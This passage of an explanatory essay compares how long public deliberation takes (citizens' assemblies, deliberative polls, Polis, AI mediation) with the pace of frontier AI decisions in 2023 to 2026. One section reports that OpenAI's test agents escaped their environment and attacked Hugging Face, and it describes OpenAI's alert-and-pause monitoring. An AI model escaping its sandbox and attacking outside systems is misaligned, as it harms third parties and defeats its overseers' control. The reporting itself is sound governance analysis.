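# Whether deliberative technology can keep pace with decisions about AI development

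## What deliberative technology is and who decides about frontier AI

Deliberative technology means the methods and software that help a group learn about an issue, discuss it and reach a joint judgement. One method is selection by lottery, which ancient Athens used to fill public bodies and governments now use to fill citizens' assemblies. Newer tools include programs that sort thousands of online comments by opinion or draft a compromise text for people who disagree. Since about 2023, researchers, civic groups and some AI companies have proposed using these tools to give the public a part in deciding how companies and states develop the most capable AI systems. Whether that can work depends on how fast the decisions come and whether anyone has to follow the result.

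### Deliberation, polling, voting and lobbying

*Deliberation and Development* (2015) minimally defines deliberation as any mutual communication in which people weigh and reflect on their preferences, values and interests regarding a matter of common concern. A thoughtful argument over dinner would meet this definition. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that keeps records on public deliberation, has a stricter definition, in which participants weigh evidence, consider a wide range of perspectives and look for common ground. It distinguishes deliberation from debate (where the aim is to win), bargaining (where people trade concessions) and dialogue that seeks understanding but no decision.

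Deliberative technology depends on people being able to change their minds. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) treats this change in preferences as the core of the process. Participants learn facts as well as what others want and why, and they may arrive at an option that nobody saw at the start.

An opinion poll leaves that step out. It records what people think when they are asked, and most people have had little reason to study the question because one person's effort will hardly change the outcome. *Eight Ways to Institutionalise Deliberative Democracy* (Chwalisz, 2021) contrasts these "top-of-mind opinions" with the considered public judgement that deliberation is meant to produce. A poll can show that a majority wants stricter rules for AI without showing which rules they want or what they would give up to get them.

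Voting settles a matter by counting preferences, regardless of the reasons behind them. It can be combined with deliberation, which normally comes first. The Alan Turing Institute's *Deliberative Values* places deliberation before the decision and treats voting as a separate process. Members of a deliberative body often vote, but the OECD describes the vote as a step towards "rough consensus", a proposal that a large proportion of members can at least live with, or as a fallback when they cannot find one.

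Lobbying means pressing one interest on a decision-maker, and lobbyists need not represent the public or listen to anyone. Chwalisz argues that people picked by lottery are harder for interest groups to capture because they don't run campaigns or raise funds. The argument is sound for the selection of members but weaker for the selection of experts and briefing papers, because someone still has to choose these, and well-funded interest groups have strong reason to influence that choice.

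### Four ways of organising it

Writers disagree about how much the phrase "deliberative technology" covers. The Toda Peace Institute's *Interoperable Deliberative Technology* applies the phrase to software platforms where people add policy ideas and mark the ideas of others that they support. Konya and colleagues include processes as well as tools, so an assembly in a hotel conference room also counts. The wider sense is more useful here because the software and the older methods both try to overcome the difficulty of deliberating in large groups. Ten people can hear everything the others think, but in a group of a few hundred, as Konya and colleagues point out, no participant has time to take in every view and no moderator can keep track of them.

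The political scientist James Fishkin calls this trade-off a trilemma. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* summarises it as a tension between counting everyone equally, including as many people as possible and having them think carefully. A mass vote includes many people and counts them equally but involves little careful thought, while a small, well-run meeting achieves equality and careful thought but includes very few people.

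A citizens' assembly is a small body of ordinary people, chosen by lot to mirror a population, that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. The lottery, called sortition, usually has two rounds. A public authority first invites a very large number of people at random. A second draw among those who volunteer then picks members who together match the population on traits such as age, sex, region and education. This corrects for much of the self-selection among volunteers, but not all of it, because people who ignore the invitation never enter the second draw. Ovadya (2023), in *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, puts the size at forty to eight hundred people and the work at forty hours or more, with pay and childcare so that people with jobs and families can attend. Members learn from experts and interested parties, weigh the evidence with the help of facilitators, and draft recommendations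 in their own words. In the process described in the OECD's *Deliberative Democracy Toolbox Overview*, the authority then responds to each recommendation and gives its reasons. The OECD had collected 574 examples of assemblies and similar bodies by 2021.

Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers first survey a random, representative sample, then send members of the sample balanced briefing material and bring them together for a weekend. Participants work out questions in small groups with trained moderators, and competing experts and politicians respond. At the end, the organisers repeat the original questionnaire and measure how the answers have changed. In a poll on Korean unification in August 2011, support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to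 78%. A deliberative poll produces percentages that estimate what the whole public would think if everyone could have had the same weekend, whereas an assembly produces written recommendations.

Online opinion-mapping platforms go for numbers. The best known is Polis, an open-source program on which participants write short statements and vote on one another's by clicking agree, disagree or pass. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain the steps. The program stores the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement (+1 for agree, −1 for disagree, 0 for pass). It compresses the table into a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike sit close together, and divides the map into between two and five opinion groups. It then looks for statements that every group tends to support, by multiplying together the estimated share of each group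 that agrees:

$$C(c) = \prod_{g} P_{\text{agree}}(g, c)$$

Here *c* is a statement and *g* runs over the groups. Multiplying across groups prevents a large group from giving a statement a high score by size alone. Suppose one group has three quarters of the participants and another has the rest. A statement that 90% of the large group and 10% of the small one accept has 70% support overall, but scores only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A statement with 60% support in both groups scores 0.36.

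Taiwan used Polis in public discussions on how to regulate Uber. But under the OECD's strict definition, using Polis alone looks closer to giving opinions than to deliberating, because participants don't have to learn anything before voting and don't respond to each other's reasons. Small and colleagues describe the output as a map to feed into later stages.

In an AI-mediated discussion, a language model does the work of a human mediator. The leading example is the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with it involving 5,734 participants. Members of a small group each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts possible group statements, for instance 32 of them. A second model predicts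 how each member would rank the drafts, and a ranked-choice voting rule combines these predictions to pick a winner before the group sees any drafts. The members then rank the leading statements themselves and write critiques of the winner, which the system uses to produce a revised set for another ranking. The members can do all this without speaking to each other directly, which makes the process quick but unusual as a discussion.

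### Who makes the choices about frontier AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Few exist because the chips, electricity and staff cost more than most organisations can raise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, and Meta and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not far behind.

The governments of the United States and China have the most influence over frontier AI. The United States has jurisdiction over the leading companies and restricts exports of advanced chips. China has jurisdiction over their main foreign rivals, and its regulators require companies to register chatbots that serve the public. A few other regulators have some influence, chiefly the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act.

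The choices themselves are of several kinds, and a method of deliberation that suits one may be useless for another:

- Starting a training run. A developer commits computing power and money to a new model, and in doing so largely settles how capable its next system will be.
- Using a model internally to build its successor. A finished model can write code and run experiments for the next one before anyone outside the company has seen it. Taken far enough this becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building more capable AI systems.
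- Releasing a model. A company can sell access and keep the power to withdraw it, or publish the model for anyone to download. Ovadya notes that nobody can "unrelease" an open system.
- Responding to an incident. When criminals misuse a model, or it behaves in a way its makers did not expect, someone has to decide whether to restrict it, repair it or take it offline.
- Writing the rules for a model's behaviour: what it refuses, whose instructions take priority, how it handles questions on which people disagree.
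- Passing laws. Legislatures and ministries decide which duties developers have and what happens to those who break them.

Apart from lawmaking, developers make most of these choices, and governments tend to get involved later or play a minor part. Ovadya observed in 2023 that, outside authoritarian states, it was primarily AI companies that decided which principles their systems should follow. The public had no established role even in plans for reform. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) describes a hearing in the US Congress that year at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI optimism, both called for a new regulatory agency, but neither mentioned ordinary citizens.

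### The hope placed in better tools

The hope that better tools for collective decision-making can strengthen a society's control over AI has two well-known sources. One is "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", or d/acc, a philosophy that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set out in 2023 and revisited in *d/acc* (2025). It calls for speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves ahead of those that help them do harm. The other is *Plurality*, a book in which the economist Glen Weyl and Taiwan's former digital minister, Audrey Tang, seek to support democracy through digital technology. Buterin discusses their approach at length in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (2024).

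Others have turned this hope into specific proposals. Landemore and colleagues propose a global assembly, commissioned by the United Nations, that would agree on boundaries for AI and a universal bill of rights, while local assemblies would work out particular policies. Konya and colleagues go furthest, suggesting that AI could improve the tools of deliberation while deliberation steers AI, so that public control would improve as the systems did. This would remove much of the worry about whether deliberation can keep pace with AI, but they claim only that it may be possible.

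Many of the people who hold this hope also have a stake in the tools. Konya works at Remesh, which makes a deliberation platform, and both Ovadya and Landemore have advised OpenAI's grant programme for democratic experiments. This work also gives them expertise, so it isn't a reason to dismiss them, but their forecasts need outside evidence. Weinberg (2026) is more cautious in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, arguing that the tools for large-scale deliberation already exist but public institutions lack the staff, purchasing rules, audit capacity and legal frameworks to use them responsibly.

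### Time and authority

Deliberation about AI can fail because it comes too late or because nobody has to act on the result. Ovadya thought that AI was advancing far faster than the capacity to run democratic processes. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) describe parliaments, governments and regulators as struggling to keep pace with technologies that develop faster than the law. According to Weinberg, a recurrent criticism of public participation is that officials respond opaquely or not at all to citizens' recommendations. A remedy for one problem may do nothing for the other. Faster software does not help an assembly whose sponsor is free to ignore it, and a legal duty to follow the public's decision does little good if the decision comes after the model has been released.

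A tempo mismatch occurs when process time plus uptake exceeds the decision window. For example, the boiler in a block of flats fails, and a supplier offers a replacement at a price that holds for seven days. Those seven days are the decision window, the time between a choice becoming live and its being settled in practice. The residents need five days to gather information, call a meeting and agree. This is the process time, which runs from commissioning a deliberation to having a result that a decision-maker can use. The managing agent then takes three days to read the minutes and place the order. This is uptake, the stage in which an authority answers, adopts, changes or ignores the result. Together they take eight days, so the offer lapses before the order is placed, even though the residents finished with two days to spare.

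Even if the agent had been quicker, the residents' judgement would not have lasted forever. They chose gas over a heat pump at this year's prices, and a new subsidy next spring could make that a poor choice. The validity period is how long a public judgement remains applicable before events make it out of date. For judgements about AI, a new capability can end that period.

All of this assumes the residents have the final say. If a landlord owns the building and asked for their views as a courtesy, the residents could agree within the hour and the landlord could still order a different boiler.

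## How quickly frontier AI decisions are made

Companies usually announce only the end of a decision window. They also discuss many choices internally for weeks before anyone else hears of them, so the window can be much shorter for the public than for the people deciding.

### Responding to an incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the dates. The main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert. Staff found evidence on 20 July that their own agents were responsible,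 and the company admitted it publicly on 21 July.

The admission came two days after the alert but eight days after the peak ended. For most of those eight days, nobody at OpenAI made a decision because nobody there knew one was needed. The company later conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. If the report is right, the choice about how tightly to secure the tests had been open for months, but only insiders could have made it.

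METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI's admission. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. A citizens' assembly that wanted independent evidence would have had to wait about five weeks for it.

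OpenAI has since made one kind of decision even faster. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages staff when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An outside body could not take part in a decision made that quickly, but it could have discussed the rule during the weeks when OpenAI was writing it.

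### Pausing training

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the work case by case and let some of it resume. On 7 August it concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI would slow Astra's development. A White House official said the company had told the administration voluntarily.

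On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. This was the first time it had paused any part of AI development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI gave no start or end date, but its post describes the pause in the past tense. If the two weeks were over by 18 August, they had begun by 4 August, before the finding about Astra, and the public learned of the pause too late to argue for a longer one.

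OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold on 18 August, and the company had set no date for starting it. Outsiders rarely know that a training run is undecided, but even in this case, when they did, OpenAI offered them no part in the decision beyond a general intention to involve "external organizations" as its approach developed.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her argument that pacing doesn't mean a fixed delay, but companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. The article also notes that the public has no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic will take enough time.

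### Releasing a model

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that the company had compressed safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week. OpenAI denied cutting corners. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the time given to testers had fallen from months to days. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the paper that testers discovered some of the model's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

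Anthropic took a slower route with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In April 2026 it gave access only to selected organisations. In June it released a safer version more widely, which its head of product management told Axios was "deliberately more conservative". In the two months or so between these releases, people outside the company knew that such a model existed and could have debated the terms of its release, but Anthropic made both decisions itself.

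New models arrive at similar intervals. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which tracks models on a set of machine-learning tasks, lists four releases, one to three months apart, that each outperformed the last: OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic released models about two months apart in the first half of 2026, in February, April and June. OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol by late August and introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about three months after slowing work on it. Google took longer between whole-number versions and had reached Gemini 4 by October.

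These intervals measure the time between releases, which can be shorter than the time a company has to decide on each one, because it may spend many months on a model while also working on the next. The intervals still matter for a public body. If its process takes longer than two or three months, it will often report on a model that the developer has already replaced.

### The White House accord

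On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for companies to slow down (Amodei, 2026). It proposed three steps: permanent outside evaluators inside every frontier developer, common standards and limits among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. It also said that society must have a say and that slower progress would leave more time for public deliberation. Anthropic adopted the first step with immediate effect, so the decision became public and was settled on the same day (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

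Seventeen days later, on 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Its voluntary steps include internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The one-page text has no penalties and, at signing, had no timetable.

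Writing the accord took less than the seventeen days between the two public events. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation involving Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, at a state dinner the week before the signing. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg had been talking to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. He then spoke to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft before the White House lunch at which the companies agreed to it. The same article reports that administration officials helped shape the text, and that Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders came to the lunch but their companies did not sign.

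The public was the last to see the accord. The White House had not released the details when Trump and Johnson announced it that afternoon, so *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) could not yet report its scope or enforcement. Trump posted the text late that evening.

The pace then slowed. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force and the companies did not set dates until 3 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce how it will implement the controls by 31 December. The companies have committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and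 they aim to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

The second deadline falls 124 days after the signing. The meaning of "robust internal controls" depends on standards that had not yet been written, so much of the accord's substance was still undecided when it was signed. A public process might have influenced those standards if the task force or the companies had asked for one in October, though it could not have influenced the accord's text, which a few people drafted in about a week.

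Legislation is slower still. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act and worries that governments' early steps are "at least a year out of step" with the technology. He helps to widen this gap, since he runs one of the companies that set the pace, but few people dispute that it exists.

### The windows compared

The table includes an older case, the November 2023 fight over who should run OpenAI. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Investors pressed for his return, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Late on 21 November the company announced an agreement to bring him back under a new board.

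| Decision | Became live | Settled | Who took part | How reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs OpenAI | 17 November 2023, in public; weeks earlier on the board | 21 November 2023 | Board, executives, investors, staff | The dismissal lasted four days; the change of board lasted |
| Finding and admitting the cause of the Hugging Face attack | 19 July 2026, with the alert | 21 July 2026 | OpenAI staff | Nobody can undo the breach or the disclosure |
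| Slowing Astra | By 7 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, which informed the White House | Fully; OpenAI can speed up again |
| Two-week training pause | After the July incident | Over by 18 August 2026, on the wording of OpenAI's post | OpenAI | Fully |
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview | Before April 2026 | April 2026 | Anthropic | Partly; Anthropic can withdraw access but not what users have learned |
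| Signing the White House accord | 12 September 2026 at the earliest; the draft came about a week before signing | 29 September 2026 | Six companies, the President, the Speaker, officials | Easily; the accord is voluntary |
| Standards under the accord | 29 September 2026 | Due 31 January 2027 | The six companies and the task force | Easily |

Only some of these decisions were as quick as they look. Nobody could have scheduled the response to the July alert, and the settlement that brought Altman back was improvised over a weekend and two working days. But board members had been privately discussing his dismissal for weeks before it became public on the Friday.

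OpenAI had settled part of its decision to slow Astra in advance, although this also looks like a decision made in a day. Under its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, the company had already committed to pausing development when a model reached the Critical threshold. In August 2026 it had to judge whether Astra might have reached that level. The harder question of what to do if a model did had been open to public debate for more than two years. A company can abandon such a commitment, however, and Axios notes that Anthropic withdrew its own pause pledge in February 2026.

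The accord falls somewhere in between. Its drafters worked quickly, but they built on existing proposals and practices. Anthropic had already proposed mandatory testing by outside parties, and companies were already taking several of the measures. The people at the lunch arrived with positions that their staff had prepared over months. A randomly chosen public body, convened on the day of Amodei's essay, would have spent those seventeen days learning the basics of frontier models.

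For releases, training runs and negotiated agreements, secrecy shortens the time the public has to deliberate at least as much as speed does. These take long enough to prepare that some deliberation could happen during the preparation, provided that someone outside knows it has begun. This doesn't apply to incidents, which even the company may discover late.

### How fast the models change

The pace of AI progress affects how soon the next decision comes and how long a public judgement stays valid. The usual measure is METR's time horizon: the length of task, counted in the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then run a model on the tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

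$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here *t* is how long a task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. A horizon of 27 hours therefore means the model completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, though it may finish them much sooner.

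*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. In January METR (2026) had put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, or 4.3 months. At the newer rate, a horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about sevenfold at the January rate. The best public models had a horizon of around an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours, though on a newer and harder set of tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which used different tasks, estimated a doubling time of 4.8 months, give or take about a month.

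If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would slightly more than double in the 124 days between the accord's signing and its January deadline. Standards drafted for September's models would then apply to models that can handle tasks about twice as long.

Some judgements about AI can stay current for longer than four months. Time horizons mostly concern tasks with answers that a computer can check, and models are weaker where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of this weakness by METR. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A public view on who should answer for an AI system's mistakes may stay relevant through several doublings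 of the time horizon, but a view on which systems are too weak to need supervision could be out of date before the next doubling.

The doubling time may shrink as companies use AI to build AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier because of those figures. They now expect AI systems that could replace a company's human researchers some time in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The case for a sudden speed-up would be much weaker if the true figure were 1.3, the low end of METR's range.

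### What is not public

Outsiders cannot easily check that estimate. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the best evidence on how soon the next decisions will arrive with a company that will be making them.

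The record of the July incident is also incomplete. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their investigation cannot show what OpenAI's staff noticed or missed the following week. Forlini found that OpenAI had also left out the instructions it gave the agents. It is impossible to say which finding prompted the later pause, because the pause's start and end dates are missing.

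Government timelines are no clearer. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework under which federal officials review frontier models, but the administration kept the framework confidential. On 9 September, ARI, a group that campaigns on AI policy, and its allies urged the President to publish it in their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Axios reported that even the selected companies officials briefed in August did not know how long a review would take or who would carry it out. Until those details are public, a citizens' group that wanted to comment on a model during federal review would not know whether it had days or months.

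## How long public deliberation takes, stage by stage

Most deliberative processes take six to seven months from start to finish, and their members spend about four days in meetings. These figures come from Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė's *Catching the Deliberative Wave* (OECD, 2020), which draws on 289 in-person processes held between 1986 and 2019. The OECD's *Innovative public participation* reports that online meetings had become the most common format by 2021. Newer processes may therefore be quicker.

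### The stages

The first stage is the mandate, in which an authority agrees to hold a deliberation, finds the money, chooses the question and decides what it will do with the answer. The OECD gives no average length for this stage, which depends more on politics than on method.

Organisers then prepare the material and recruit the members. Writing briefings and planning agendas took 12 weeks or more in about half of the processes with records, and at least five weeks in nearly all of them. Recruitment by lot takes roughly three to eight weeks, because organisers may send 30,000 invitations for a national process and must wait for replies before the second draw.

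Once members meet, they spend an average of 3.7 full days over 6.6 weeks learning, discussing, drafting and voting. Learning and discussion usually overlap, so the OECD doesn't time them separately.

The authority then replies and may turn the recommendations into policy or law. In 2014, 43 residents of Melbourne met six times over four months to advise on the city's ten-year budget. The council took seven months to review their advice, then accepted ten of the eleven recommendations. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė present this as a good example of a thorough response, but the review took longer than the deliberation.

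The stages add up as follows:

$$T = m + \max(p, r) + d + w + u$$

Here *m* is the time needed to settle the mandate, *p* to prepare, *r* to recruit, *d* to hold all the meetings, *w* to write up the result and *u* for uptake. Only the longer of *p* and *r* counts towards the total, because organisers can prepare and recruit at the same time. With 12 weeks of preparation, eight of recruitment and 6.6 of meetings, these stages take about 19 weeks if preparation and recruitment overlap and 27 if they don't. The OECD's six to seven months is close to the second figure. Overlapping preparation and recruitment would therefore save eight weeks, slightly more than the meetings take.

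The length of the meeting stage varies a great deal with the type of process:

| Type of process | Days of meetings | Weeks from first to last meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 18.8 | 47 |
| Citizens' jury (a smaller assembly), on separate days | 4.1 | 7 |
| Citizens' jury, on consecutive days | 3.4 | Under 1 |
| Consensus conference (a panel that questions experts) | 4.0 | 2 |
| Planning cell (a German format with parallel panels) | 3.2 | 2 |
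| Deliberative poll | 1.6 | Under 1 |

The OECD reserves the term "citizens' assembly" for the largest processes. Many bodies that use the name, including two described below, meet for only three weekends and are closer to what the OECD calls juries.

Practitioners also set minimum times. The OECD advises at least four full days for informed recommendations. Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, asks for 30 hours over four days and prefers 45 hours or more. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reproduce a checklist from the Kettering Foundation, an American research institute, that rules out public deliberation on any issue that needs an immediate response.

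### From mandate to statute in Ireland and France

In July 2016 Ireland's parliament voted to set up a citizens' assembly of 99 people and a judge. Its first subject was the Eighth Amendment, the part of the constitution that banned almost all abortions. The members held an opening meeting in October, began on abortion in late November and cast their final votes on 23 April 2017, after five weekends of meetings. The public sent in 13,075 submissions, too many for the members to read between weekends, so the organisers gave them a random sample of 300.

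The assembly recommended wide access to abortion and delivered its report in June 2017. A parliamentary committee then reviewed the question again and reported in December. Voters repealed the amendment by 66% to 34% on 25 May 2018, and the president signed the new abortion law on 20 December. The whole process took 29 months, including five for the assembly's meetings on abortion and 20 for everything after its final vote. Some of this time was unavoidable, since only a referendum can change the Irish constitution.

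France tried to shorten the last stage by having lawyers help citizens write their proposals in a form that could go straight to parliament. In July 2019 the prime minister asked 150 citizens to find fair ways of cutting the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. They met for seven long weekends between October 2019 and June 2020. Strikes and the pandemic had extended this period by several months.

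President Macron replied eight days after the final session and accepted all but three of the 149 proposals. The bill reached the cabinet in February 2021 and became law on 22 August, 14 months after the citizens voted. When the members met again that February to judge the government's response, they gave it about three out of ten. The legal drafting made the proposals easier to use, but ministers still rewrote them and parliament debated the result.

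### Two assemblies in 2026

The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience finished on 22 November 2026. Around 150 people from all 27 member states discussed subjects including AI and social media and agreed on 23 recommendations, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. The Commission describes this as three months of work. The panel met on three weekends over about nine weeks, with the second weekend online, according to the dates in *European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience* by Missions Publiques, one of the firms that ran it.

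Recruiters went door to door in 150 randomly chosen places between 22 May and 7 June, according to Mehr Demokratie's *EU Citizens' Panel to strengthen democracy* (2026). The first session began nearly 15 weeks after they finished. Counted from the first day of recruitment, the panel took six months, which matches the OECD's average.

An earlier panel gives some idea of how long the Commission may take to act. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Treating all generations fairly*, citizens adopted recommendations on fairness between generations on 16 November 2025. The Commission presented a strategy based on them 109 days later, on 5 March 2026. The strategy only sets out plans, and any new law would still have to go through the European Parliament and the member states.

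In August 2025, local journalists reported that officials in Washington State were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. About eight months later, on 2 May 2026, the state's Snohomish County began an assembly on how its own government should use AI. Over three weekends, members heard from experts, acted out scenes such as an emergency call to an AI operator, and wrote proposals. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that they passed 35 recommendations, each with at least 80% support. A proposal to use AI as a tool for employees rather than a replacement for whole departments failed with 79% support.

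New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports 40 members, but KNKX counted 29. New America also reports more than 1,000 hours of collective work, which is at least 25 hours each for 40 people, or about 34 for 29, so it is unclear whether the assembly met Involve's minimum.

The members were due to present their report on 8 July, about ten weeks after they first met. Council members had promised to consider turning it into law but had not committed to any of it. The county was already using AI to read number plates and to suggest questions to emergency call handlers. When one group saw the list of tools, a member asked why they were there at all. The assembly could still recommend audits and an oversight board for these systems, but it had come too late to advise on whether to adopt them.

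### Taiwan's fast assembly

People often cite Taiwan's assembly of March 2024 as proof that deliberation can be quick. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, describes it as a response to fraudulent investment ads that used deepfakes, realistic fake images or video made with AI. Tang recalls that the ministry sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and picked 447 people to mirror the population. They met online in groups of about ten, moderated by software.

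In a talk transcribed on archive.tw, Tang says a report summarising so many discussions usually takes days, but AI produced this one the same day. More than 85% of participants then voted for a bundle of measures. According to another talk on archive.tw, these included making social media companies liable for the full losses from scams they advertised and slowing connections to their videos. Tang says a law regulated the advertisements two months later, and that official figures show deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% during 2025.

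The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* describes a deliberative poll on how large platforms should use AI to protect the integrity of information. Seven experts met on 6 February to advise on the reading material. Text messages brought 1,760 valid replies, a response rate below 1%. On the afternoon of 23 March, the participants watched short videos, discussed policy options that the organisers had prepared, and questioned academics. On 17 April, the ministry discussed the results with large technology companies, which were willing to submit their language models for official testing.

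The accounts also differ on what the participants wanted. The ministry reports that some favoured stronger self-regulation by platforms, while others wanted heavy fines and the suspension of harmful AI systems. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports that about 85% supported stronger self-regulation, which is very different from making companies pay for victims' losses. Tang's 85% may refer to a different question. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' announcement after the event, *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly for utilizing AI to promote*, said the next step was a meeting about testing AI systems and did not mention a fraud law.

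Taiwan's cabinet approved an anti-fraud bill on 9 May, 47 days after the assembly. The bill required online advertising platforms to keep out fraudulent advertisements and to disclose any use of deepfakes. The legislature passed it on 12 July and the president promulgated it on 31 July. Tang's "two months" therefore fits the cabinet's approval better than the legislature's vote, which came almost four months after the assembly. That is still very fast for a public meeting to lead to a vote in parliament.

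Software accounts for only a small part of this speed. Automatic moderation saved the ministry from having to find dozens of human moderators, and the AI summary saved a few days. The government's text-messaging service probably saved more time, because it could reach 200,000 people without printed letters. The university and the Stanford team that ran the event had also worked together on similar polls before. The event itself lasted a single afternoon, too short to qualify for the OECD's 2020 study, which required at least one full day of meetings.

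The law passed quickly mostly because the government already wanted one. In 2023 Taiwan had amended its securities law to make platforms disclose who paid for investment advertisements and to expose them to liability for victims' losses. The 2024 bill covered banks and telephone companies as well as platforms, and ministries probably did not write all of it in the seven weeks after the assembly. Public support may have made the bill easier to pass or strengthened the rules on advertising. But the ministry claims only that the citizens' opinions "correspond" to the draft, not that they caused it.

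### Lawmaking without an assembly

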